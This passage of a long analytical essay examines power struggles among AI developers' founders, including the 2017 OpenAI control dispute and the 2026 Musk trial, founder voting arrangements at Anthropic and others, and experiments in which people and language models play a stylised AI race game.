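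DeepMind also competed with OpenAI for staff. On the day of OpenAI's launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone "massive counteroffers", and he proposed raising salaries by $100,000 to $200,000. The founding team ended up with $275,000 a year plus some Y Combinator stock. One of them had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook, so pay doesn't explain why he joined OpenAI. He may have hoped to do something historic, believed in the mission, or both.

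OpenAI publicly presented openness as its answer to concentrated power. In January 2016, after a correspondent warned Musk that publishing everything could be dangerous, Sutskever wrote to his co-founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for now because it helped with recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup".

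In an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, Altman gave another competitive reason for openness. He wanted to release a model roughly as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, before anyone else did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded" (trial exhibit, reproduced in Willison 2026). He mentioned no danger in that passage, and while someone afraid of careless newcomers might want to deter them, so might any company that prefers fewer competitors.

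His early position on regulation was similarly mixed. He told Musk in 2015 that the new organisation would "aggressively support all regulation", which is what a defensive founder would do. A month later he advised delaying a planned public letter on regulation until the project was under way.

### The fight over control in 2017

By 2017 OpenAI's founders had concluded that they would need far more money. Sutskever wrote in July that the company should increase its supply of specialised AI training chips from 600 to 5,000 as soon as possible, and that the hardware for AGI might cost up to $10 billion. He also wanted to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". That month Musk forwarded an article about China's plans for AI and called it "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman agreed, and proposed turning OpenAI into a for-profit company in 2018 and eventually into a government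 project. Hao's complaint that an empire always needs a worse empire partly applies here, but the founders already had a financial reason to change OpenAI's structure.

They then disagreed about who would be in charge. Musk wanted to own 50 to 60 percent of the shares and be chief executive. He also proposed a board on which he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he promised this would "change quickly". On 15 September his wealth manager registered a company for the purpose, according to OpenAI (2024).

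Musk's promise was weaker than it looked. He proposed that he would appoint four directors, and that Brockman, Sutskever and Altman would hold three seats. The board would then grow to 12 or 16, reducing Musk's share of the votes to a third or a quarter. But a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. Once Musk had filled his four seats, any two of his appointees could have blocked every new director and preserved his four-to-three majority.

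He may not have noticed this. He wrote the email after midnight, said he was very tired, and wrote that if everyone else on the board was truly against them, "we should probably lose". Two of the other three founders could have blocked newcomers as well, but that would only have kept Musk in control. Grossman and Hart warn about this kind of gap in their theory of ownership, since what mattered was who would hold the votes if his intentions changed.

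On 20 September Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman, under the subject line "Honest Thoughts". He told Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Sutskever wrote that Musk had said he didn't want to control the final AGI, but had shown in the negotiation that control was extremely important to him. Musk had also said that he hated being a chief executive but needed the title so that everyone would know who was in charge. Sutskever wrote that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that since they all feared Hassabis might create one, it would be a bad idea to let Musk do so.

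Musk wanted control partly to beat DeepMind, but the control he asked for frightened the allies he wanted to protect. This was a security dilemma between allies, though the term usually describes rivals.

Sutskever and Brockman had doubts about Altman too. They wrote that they hadn't been able to fully trust his judgements and didn't understand why he cared so much about being chief executive, since his stated reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals. Altman did not answer these questions in any of the emails made public. He told Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between for Musk, that he had lost a lot of trust in the two men and needed ten days away to think. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* says this power struggle led to Altman becoming chief executive.

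The pair also admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had driven their decisions, and that they had not pushed on the question of control because their shares seemed good enough. People rarely invent admissions like this, so it is some of the best evidence in the record that money mattered. Zilis's notes from August support this. She thought the two would accept Musk having nearly full control for two or three years if he gave OpenAI five to ten hours a week and they got larger stakes. Even then, they seemed to insist on a guarantee against permanent one-man control.

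Musk replied nine minutes after the email arrived. He wrote that he'd had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to stay, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" who was paying for their start-up. His fear was reasonable for a donor, since he could not force them to stay. The others had a similar problem, because they could not have forced him to give up control later.

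At the 2026 trial, Brockman testified that they had refused to give Musk "unilateral, absolute control". His testimony matches the email, but he gave it as a defendant accused of enriching himself, so the email is the better evidence. OpenAI also says that Musk wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars and that, when they discussed who would succeed him, he talked about his children controlling AGI. These claims have less support because they appear in OpenAI's own commentary, without a message from the time to back them up.

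### Brockman's private notes

Musk's lawyers in the case quoted a November 2017 journal entry in which Brockman wrote that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him, and that doing so would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

OpenAI answered by publishing more of the entry. OpenAI says Musk had asked Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit, give him two more board seats and promise to stay for a time. Brockman thought it would be a lie to accept and then start a for-profit three months later, and he and Sutskever never accepted. This context helps OpenAI because it suggests that Brockman was worried about deceiving Musk rather than planning to do it.

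Other lines in the same notes are less favorable to OpenAI. Brockman wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out", and predicted that Musk would "correctly" complain that they had not been honest about still wanting a for-profit without him. He was also pleased with a meeting where Musk doubted they could raise enough money. If they succeeded, Brockman wrote, they would have shown Musk "that we can outperform him even at something he's great at".

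Brockman feared what Musk would do with control, so his desire to get Musk out may have been defensive. His desire to beat Musk at fundraising looks more like ordinary rivalry. Brockman was writing for himself, so there is no reason to think he was faking either feeling.

The founders also knew that a good reputation was useful. Musk said on the September call that they must not "lose moral high ground". Brockman wrote to him in January 2018 that the moral high ground was their "biggest tool", and that to keep it they should try to remain a nonprofit and put more effort into safety. He added, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He could have believed this and also seen that it helped with recruitment.

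### Musk leaves

On 31 January 2018, Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, whom he had recruited from OpenAI to Tesla, had just sent him figures showing that Google dominated the papers at a leading AI conference. Karpathy suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which could use OpenAI's expertise to build self-driving cars and spend the profits on AI research. Musk forwarded the suggestion to Sutskever and Brockman and called Tesla the only path that could "even hope to hold a candle to Google".

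The plan would have addressed Musk's fear of Google and put OpenAI inside a company he ran. The others refused, and he left the board in February. That December he put the chance that OpenAI would matter next to DeepMind and Google, without a dramatic change in its work and resources, at "0%. Not 1%."

Musk's spending gives some indication of how afraid he was. In 2015 he told Brockman to announce a $1 billion commitment and said he would cover whatever others didn't provide. He gave $38 million before he left, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. Brockman's notes record Musk complaining that he hadn't expected to supply 70 percent of the cash. Brockman wondered why Musk wouldn't put in his own money and give up on Mars if he really believed that AGI would come first and change everything. Musk could have answered that there was no point in funding a project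 he expected to fail, especially one he didn't control.

The tests give mixed results for Musk. He turned down shares in OpenAI's for-profit arm several times, according to OpenAI, and in 2019 he asked Altman to state publicly that Musk had no financial interest in it, which counts against greed as a motive. But he stopped the negotiations when his partners questioned his control, although they shared his fear of DeepMind and still wanted to work with him. A founder who only wanted to guard against DeepMind would have had good reason to look for a structure that satisfied them.

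### Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence

No comparable private messages about Anthropic's founding have become public. Amodei had led research at OpenAI, including the work on GPT-3, and he left at the end of 2020 with several colleagues who shared his worries about safety. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that it is better to take people you trust and pursue your own. He seems to have wanted autonomy. Leaving also made him and his co-founders extremely rich, though they could hardly have expected that in 2021.

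Anthropic does fairly well on the tests that involve giving something up. Its founders have pledged most of their wealth to charity and share control with a trust, though they may be able to overrule the trust. In November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman, the two companies discussed a merger, according to Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost*. Reuters reported at the time that the board had also asked Amodei to replace Altman and that he had declined. Someone who only wanted power might have accepted, though OpenAI was in chaos and the job may not have been worth having.

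The fairest test is whether Anthropic slows down now that investors value it more highly than OpenAI. Amodei has called for a slower pace, but the company apparently won't do so alone. He could reasonably reply that OpenAI is close behind and that Anthropic has other rivals.

Altman and Amodei have become open enemies. In February 2026 Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials mocking advertisements in chatbots. Altman called the commercials dishonest and said that Anthropic wanted to control what people do with AI, which is close to what Musk had said about DeepMind ten years earlier. In a memo to staff that leaked the next month, Amodei accused OpenAI of misleading the public about its contract with the Pentagon, though he apologised for the tone. Each man has a commercial reason to make the other look untrustworthy. But if they believe what they say, their enmity is real, and enmity usually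 makes races more dangerous in the formal models.

According to OpenAI, Musk founded xAI in March 2023. That month he also signed an open letter calling on all developers to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. He said he wanted to offer a third option besides Google and OpenAI, and that an AI built to seek the truth would be safer than one trained to be politically correct. He may have wanted a pause and founded xAI in case nobody paused, but pausing work on the most powerful systems would also have given a newcomer like xAI time to catch up.

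By 2023 Musk feared OpenAI as well as Google. The tests predict that an acquisitive founder will find another rival to fear, but OpenAI really had become the leader and had taken billions of dollars from Microsoft. Whether he shares control is a clearer test. Musk now holds more than four fifths of the votes in the company that owns xAI, which is more control than he sought at OpenAI in 2017, when Sutskever and Brockman refused him.

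Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after helping to remove Altman, and co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June. He and his co-founders put off selling anything because, they said, commercial pressure distracts developers from safety. That decision gives up revenue, and in 2025 Sutskever also turned down Meta's approach to buy the company. Both decisions are evidence against greed as his motive, but not against ambition, because he kept his independence and the chance to be the one who builds safe superintelligence. In 2017 he had asked what would stop Musk from becoming a dictator, but his own company has published little about who could overrule him.

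Another commenter on the email archive suggested that if people like Musk and Altman mainly want to do the most important thing themselves, they should rarely make a serious attempt to join someone else's project and improve it. In 2015, Altman and Musk seem to have moved quickly from fearing Google to starting a competitor, though Musk had earlier invested in DeepMind. Amodei and Sutskever fit the pattern less well, since Amodei spent more than four years at OpenAI before he left, and Sutskever spent more than eight.

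### The trial and the appeal

Musk's complaint of November 2024 contained 26 claims. He dropped his fraud claims just before the trial in April 2026, which left two, as Fortune (2026) reported. These were that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust by turning a nonprofit he had funded into a commercial business, and that they had unjustly enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. Musk wanted $150 billion to go to a charitable trust and asked the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026).

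Musk could present the lawsuit as selfless because the money would have gone to charity. But a victory would have crippled xAI's main American competitor, and an analyst told Axios that it could have forced Altman out again. Each side accused the other of using a public purpose as cover for a private one. OpenAI's lead lawyer, Bill Savitt, called the case an attempt to sabotage a competitor, while Musk said that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by "stealing a charity".

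On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, so they did not decide either accusation. He had to show harm after a cutoff date, which fell between August 2021 and August 2022 depending on the claim, and the jurors found that any harm came earlier. According to The Decoder (2026), they answered only the verdict form's questions about time limits. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and said that a substantial amount of evidence supported it.

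Many observers still concluded that the motive was power. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 letter, told Axios that nobody could believe love of humanity was driving any of this. "It's power," he said. The exhibits partly support him, since they show the founders fighting hard over shares, titles and votes. But ambition alone is hard to square with an email in which two of them told a man they badly wanted to work with that he should not have absolute control over AGI. They risked losing most of their funding by sending it.

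Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal. On 19 May he asked the judge to enter a final judgment on the claims he had lost, because he normally couldn't appeal while other parts of the case were unresolved. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a legal analysis written after 10 August, found that the judge had not yet entered one and that Musk had filed no formal notice of appeal. News reports of an appeal that summer concerned a separate lawsuit by xAI over trade secrets.

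The rest of the case continued. Musk and xAI still accused OpenAI and Microsoft of suppressing competition, though the judge doubted this because competition in AI is so fierce. OpenAI had countersued for harassment. In July she appointed a retired federal judge, R. David Proctor, to seek a settlement, according to NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator*. A settlement would probably leave the original accusations undecided. Even if Musk appealed and won, a court would still have to decide whether OpenAI's founders had broken a legal promise to him, which they could have done out of either fear or ambition.

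## Struggles over control inside the companies

DeepMind's founders shared Musk and Altman's worry about what Google would do with DeepMind's technology. After selling the company to Google, they spent years trying to regain some control over it. Since then, founders and staff at other developers have also tried to protect themselves from the people who own or employ them. Some have succeeded, usually by making themselves harder to stop.

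### DeepMind and its owner

Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman sold DeepMind to Google in 2014. Analytics India Magazine's *Google Turns Down DeepMind’s Autonomy Bid* gives the price as $600 million, though reports vary. The founders wanted Google's money and computers, but they also asked for an ethics board to oversee the technology and a promise that Google would not use it for weapons. Google agreed, but never announced who sat on the board, and outsiders could not check whether it did anything. The journalist Hal Hodson reported in 2019 that a confidential agreement gave this board control of any AGI DeepMind built. If so, the founders had tried to settle who would control AGI before it existed.

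DeepMind's managers kept negotiating for independence from Google. They argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build, according to Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021). Their proposals included a partial spinout and a legal structure like a nonprofit's, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Singh's *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (2021). Google ended the talks in April 2021 and left the review of DeepMind's work to an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives.

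DeepMind had little to bargain with. Google owned the company, supplied its computers and covered its losses. In 2019, Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. The founders could threaten to leave, but they would have needed another backer as rich as Google.

Their proposals look defensive, since a nonprofit-style structure would probably have limited their own profits as well as Google's. But it would also have left them in charge, so they may still have wanted power for its own sake. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge. He lost much of DeepMind's independence but gained a far larger organisation. In Lammers and colleagues' terms, he got influence instead of autonomy, and he has stayed.

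In 2024, about 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts. Google kept the contracts, and in February 2025 it dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons.

### The removal of Altman

OpenAI's founders tried to avoid DeepMind's position by keeping a nonprofit in charge. In 2019 they set up a company with capped profits. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would receive anything beyond the caps. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and had committed about $13 billion by 2023. It had no seat on the board, but OpenAI trained and ran its models in Microsoft's data centres.

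Altman owned no shares in the company and presented the nonprofit's power over him as a safeguard. "The board can fire me, I think that's important," he told Bloomberg in June 2023.

On 17 November 2023 the board fired Altman. Four of its six members, Sutskever and the outside directors Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, said that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, and gave almost no other explanation. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to go to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Within five days the company agreed to take Altman back, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats.

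The staff had a lot of money at stake. Investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, nearly three times its valuation of about $29 billion earlier in the year. Employees probably would not have received that price if Altman and most of the researchers had left. The sale went ahead after he returned.

But money may not have been the main reason people signed. The board had given them no good explanation, many of them liked Altman, and once most of the company had signed, it was easier to sign than to refuse. Toner later said that employees believed OpenAI would collapse without him and that some feared retaliation. We can't tell from the number of signatures how much each reason mattered. Still, it is hard to see the letter as a demand for autonomy, since the signatories threatened to join a company where they would have had much less.

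It is unclear whether the dispute between Altman and OpenAI's old board was about safety. A law firm that the new board hired concluded that trust had broken down, and that the old board had not acted out of concern about safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings. At the 2026 trial, Toner and McCauley were among several witnesses who described concerns about Altman's truthfulness, according to the Los Angeles Times. A board can't supervise a chief executive whose reports it doesn't believe, so their complaint was relevant to safety even if no particular model was in dispute.

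The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they could not make anyone work for his successor or stop Microsoft from hiring the people who refused. The outside directors held no shares, which kept their judgement free of financial interest but left them with nothing to offer employees who were about to lose a lot of money. The staff and Microsoft were a stronger check than the board, but they had good reasons of their own to want OpenAI to keep growing.

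### How the 2025 restructuring changed OpenAI

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure in which the nonprofit would no longer control the company. It dropped this plan five months later, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who are responsible for protecting charitable assets in their states. The restructuring of October 2025 kept the nonprofit in control but removed the caps on profits. The nonprofit then held 26 percent of the company, Microsoft held about 27 percent, and other investors and current and former employees held the remaining 47 percent.

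The nonprofit had exchanged a claim on everything above the caps for an ordinary shareholding, plus a right to more shares if OpenAI did very well. Suppose the caps would have let everyone else take $300 billion (an invented figure). If OpenAI eventually paid out $400 billion, the nonprofit would have received $100 billion under the old rules and would get $104 billion from a 26 percent stake. If OpenAI paid out $2 trillion, it would have received $1.7 trillion under the old rules and would get $520 billion from the stake. So the nonprofit probably lost the most in the case its founders cared about, where AGI makes one company enormously rich.

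OpenAI's board also lost some control over Microsoft. Under the companies' earlier contract, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI, and the board alone decided when OpenAI had reached it. Under the 2025 agreement, an independent panel of experts must confirm any such decision. The attorneys general, by contrast, obtained a commitment that directors would put OpenAI's mission ahead of shareholders' interests when deciding questions of safety.

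A stock listing would test that commitment, because new shareholders would want OpenAI to put their interests first. Fortune (2026) quotes an observer who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change the agreement if its structure prevented a good price. In September, Altman said OpenAI would delay its listing amid concerns about safety (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*). Brockman has since said the company could be ready in 2027.

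The delay may show that Altman can resist investors who want their money out. But OpenAI also had a financial reason to wait. Brockman called its first two quarters of 2026 "pretty rough", but annualised revenue grew by 70 percent in the third (Perez, 2026, *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027*). A few more quarters of such growth would raise the share price.

### Who can overrule a founder

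Founders have used several legal devices to avoid what happened to DeepMind's founders and, briefly, to Altman.

| Developer | Who chooses the directors | Who could dismiss the leader |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The nonprofit's board, which also fills its own empty seats | The directors, if staff and partners accept it |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven, and the founders' special share decides the other three | A majority of the directors |
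| Meta | Zuckerberg | Nobody, unless he agrees |
| xAI | Musk, through SpaceX | Nobody, unless he agrees |
| Google DeepMind | Page and Brin, if they vote together, through Alphabet | Alphabet's management |

A founder whose shares carry ten votes each, like Zuckerberg's, can hold a majority of the votes while owning just over 9 percent of the company, if everyone else has one vote per share. Meta shareholders regularly propose ending this arrangement, but Zuckerberg votes the proposals down.

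Ten-vote shares still tie control partly to wealth. A founder who owned 20 percent of a company in this form would have 71 percent of the votes. If he gave away four fifths of his shares and they became ordinary ones, he would have 29 percent. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away that proportion of their shares, but their special share lets them do so without losing control. It carries 50.1 percent of the votes however many shares the company issues, and Lichtenberg notes that the founders could keep this control after giving away 98 percent of their holdings. A founder might design such a share to be generous without losing protection from investors, or because he wanted power more than money.

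Anthropic's leaders had no extra votes until the company prepared to list, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, which describes the votes as a way to insulate the founders from outside shareholders. The existing shareholders had to approve the change. Including the votes from their ordinary shares, the seven founders now together hold about 61 percent of the votes.

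Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven founders decide how to vote the special share, so no single founder controls it. If they can't form a majority, it follows the votes of the ordinary shares. This rule will matter more once a founder has left, because seven people can't tie on a yes-or-no question unless someone abstains. The share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining. Amodei therefore has less personal control than Zuckerberg or Musk, though all seven founders left OpenAI together and may rarely disagree.

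Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to be the check on them. Its trustees choose their own successors, and four of its five seats are filled. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. They also can't dismiss Amodei themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. To remove him, they would have to persuade the four directors they elect, or replace those directors with people who would do it.

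If that happened, Anthropic's trustees could face a revolt like the one OpenAI's directors faced, since the chief executive's colleagues have already followed him out of another company. The trustees may also be in a weaker legal position, because Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees agree. The employees would presumably give their agreement through a class of shares Anthropic has created for them, which carries votes on a few specified matters. They might then only need to vote, rather than threaten to resign as OpenAI's staff did to bring Altman back.

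The filing also describes an arrangement that weakens the separation between the founders and their overseers. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Nasdaq does not require a company under this kind of control to have an independent committee for nominating directors, and Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister, on that committee.

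According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, Anthropic warns shareholders in the filing that the founders' interests may differ from theirs, that the founders' votes do not depend on how much of the company they own, and that removing directors will be harder. The arrangement also puts people outside the company at risk, because if Amodei became reckless, shareholders who noticed could do nothing except sell. The same would be true at Meta and SpaceX, which have no trust to appeal to.

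### Whether founder control lets a company slow down

The best defence of founder control is that somebody has to be able to refuse investors. Shareholders usually gain when a product comes out early and bear little of the harm if it hurts other people. If they could replace the chief executive, they might fire one who delayed a profitable model for six months of testing. Anthropic has told investors that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at their expense, and the founders' votes let it do so without the investors' permission.

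Investors don't always want companies to hurry, though. In 2022 many of Meta's shareholders wanted Zuckerberg to spend less on virtual reality. He had already spent tens of billions of dollars on it and could continue because nobody could outvote him. In 2025 he spent heavily again, this time to catch up in AI. His control of Meta has mostly let him move faster than his investors wanted. Founder control removes outside pressure both to speed up and to slow down, so its effect on safety depends on what the founder wants.

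It is also unclear whether investors do worse when founders keep control. Wasserman found that start-ups were worth less when they did. But figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, reported by Lichtenberg, seem to show the opposite. In his data, which go back to 1980, technology companies with more than one class of shares did about 19 percentage points better than similar stocks in the three years after listing, while those with a single class did 2.4 points worse. The most likely explanation is that founders of very promising companies can get extra votes. In 2025, 15 of the 31 American technology companies that listed had more than one class. If investors will accept such terms from any company they badly want to invest in, they are unlikely to act as a check on the most successful AI developers.

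Voting control doesn't free a founder from having to pay the company's bills, and Anthropic's are large. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion of the company's nearly $900 billion in commitments falls due within twelve months. At the end of September, Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. The listing and a private sale of shares to business partners then raised about $105 billion more.

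So Anthropic could probably pay next year's bills even if it delayed its next models and its revenue stopped growing. This supports Amodei's claim that the listing strengthened the company's resolve, at least for a year or so. But its cash covers only about a quarter of what it has committed to spend. Even if shareholders can't dismiss a founder, the company can still run out of money, and a long slowdown would probably require Anthropic's suppliers to agree to new terms.

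Going public also gives the founders a share price to worry about. They can ignore shareholders' votes, but a falling price would make it harder to keep employees, who also own shares.

### What staff could afford to say

An employee who leaves a company over a disagreement ordinarily keeps her vested shares, meaning those she has already earned. Until May 2024, however, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made the promise. Anyone who refused could lose their vested shares. OpenAI could also exclude them from the occasional sales to investors that were almost the only way to turn its shares into cash.

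Under these terms, employees with more equity had more to lose by speaking out. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign. His shares were worth about $1.7 million, most of what his family owned. The following month Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox, and OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares and released most former employees from their promises. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat, although Piper found his signature on company documents that allowed it.

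Kokotajlo's choice is unusually good evidence of motive, because he was willing to lose the money and had no company to run afterwards. It doesn't show that wealth makes people outspoken, since colleagues with more money than he had presumably signed the agreement. OpenAI had turned the wealth that should have protected them into a reason to keep quiet.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published a letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six signed anonymously. They pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, while many dangerous uses of AI are legal. They asked companies to stop punishing criticism about risks, to create an anonymous way to reach boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to retaliate against employees who went public after other methods had failed.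 Some of the signatories had already left their companies, so the letter partly reflects what people felt able to say only after leaving.

A year later, researchers had much more bargaining power over pay. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though a Meta executive said he was exaggerating. The New York Times reported that Meta offered Matt Deitke, who was 24, about $250 million over four years. At that rate, he would take about two months to earn the $10 million that people in San Francisco considered enough to escape the underclass. Fear of losing one's livelihood can't explain offers of this size, or why people who had already made that much kept working.

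Amodei said Anthropic would not match such offers to individuals, and many of its staff stayed anyway. They may have believed in the company, but they also gained financially as its valuation rose from $61.5 billion in the spring of 2025 to about $1.5 trillion when it listed. They couldn't have known this in advance, but they could reasonably have hoped for a large gain, so their loyalty is weaker evidence of conviction than Kokotajlo's refusal.

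The listing makes Anthropic's staff less dependent on the company, which rising paper wealth alone did not do. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first day, according to The Tech Portal, and most of the remaining restrictions end within 180 days. The founders must wait up to a year. An engineer with $10 million in shares could therefore get about $1 million before tax on the first day. After the restrictions end, she can sell on the open market without asking her employer to include her in a sale. American law also protects employees of listed companies who report that the company misled investors.

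She will still have to keep trade secrets, and she gives up any shares she has not yet earned. More importantly, her savings let her leave but don't let her change what the company does. When Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, he said publicly that safety had taken second place to products. He joined Anthropic, and OpenAI disbanded his team. OpenAI's staff did change the company's course in November 2023, but more than 700 of them had to threaten to leave together, and they did so to restore the chief executive whom the board had tried to remove.

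## Whether competing developers take more risk in practice

A founder who controls her company can slow it down, but she may not dare to if a rival is close behind. The race models predict that she will then take fewer precautions. This is hard to test because nobody can observe the same AI industry without rivals. The evidence comes instead from experiments that put volunteers and language models in small artificial races, and from what companies did when competition was strong.

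### People in an artificial race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, who also worked on the model of races with many rounds, ran the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and paired them. Each person ran an imaginary company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the company forward 1 step, and an unsafe choice moved it 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

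An unsafe move also earned 1.4 units more in that round, whatever the rival did. But at the end of the game, the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe. The maximum was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a winner who had been unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

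The paper's formulas show what players could expect to earn, on average, if each did the same thing in every round:

| What the players do | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Safe against an unsafe rival | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe against a safe rival | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Both always unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

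With a maximum risk of 10 percent, playing unsafe gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does. In the other two versions, players who can't change strategy do best by choosing the same one as their rival, as in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected people's willingness to take risks, measured in a separate gambling task, to affect how often they made unsafe moves. But players chose the unsafe move about 56 percent of the time in both versions, and their choices in the gambling task didn't predict how they played. The researchers added the 10 percent version after seeing that people were not behaving as their model predicted. Unsafe moves rose to 64 percent there, so players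 did respond somewhat to risk.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. After a safe move, players were more likely to switch to an unsafe one if their rival had just made an unsafe move. The coefficient was 0.607, which multiplies the odds by about 1.8 and would raise a 50 percent chance of an unsafe move to about 65 percent. When both players had just played safe, the one who was ahead was less likely to make an unsafe move. The coefficient was −0.296 per step (p = 0.048), so a lead of one step would lower a 50 percent chance to about 43 percent.

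These results are exploratory, meaning that the researchers chose the analyses after seeing the data. If a lead made no difference, a result at least as strong as this one would still occur by chance about 5 percent of the time, so a researcher who tried 20 such comparisons should expect about one. An exploratory result is therefore weak evidence, though it is a good reason to run a new experiment.

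The effect of a rival's last move seems fairly reliable, because it appeared in every version of the main analysis. It was weaker, with a coefficient of 0.282 (p = 0.057), in a preplanned regression that allowed some pairs to be more prone to unsafe play than others.

The evidence for an effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is much weaker. The effect was not statistically significant when the analysis left out each player's first-round actions. A simpler analysis, which tested for a single effect of position across all situations, found no clear effect. Players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to follow one of their own unsafe moves with another.

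Even a solid result would not show that rivalry lowers safety, because every player had a rival. To test that, researchers would need to compare these players with people who developed the same technology alone, for the same rewards and with the same risk of a setback.

### Language models in the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to language models. Seven models played against copies of themselves, and the researchers compared 60 records of play from each with 340 from the human experiment. The models differed enormously in how often they made unsafe moves during the first five rounds:

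| Player | Unsafe moves |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

Players with similar averages could behave differently. Claude Opus 5 made unsafe moves almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, while people made plenty of them at every level of risk. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did. It predicted very little of what GPT-5-nano did, and the gap between the players mattered most for that model.

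The researchers also ran games with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano's rates of unsafe moves were 16, 27 and 22 percent, and GPT-5.4-nano's were 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of competitors. But adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so this isn't a clean test of whether more rivals make a race less safe.

It is unclear whether the models understood the game. The researchers tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 685 questions. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. Small changes in presentation could also alter how it played. Instructions about character had a much larger effect on other models. Telling a model that it was playing an executive with the highest of six levels of risk tolerance, instead of the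 lowest, raised its rate of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Because these effects are so large, the percentages in the table are weak evidence of any general attitude to safety.

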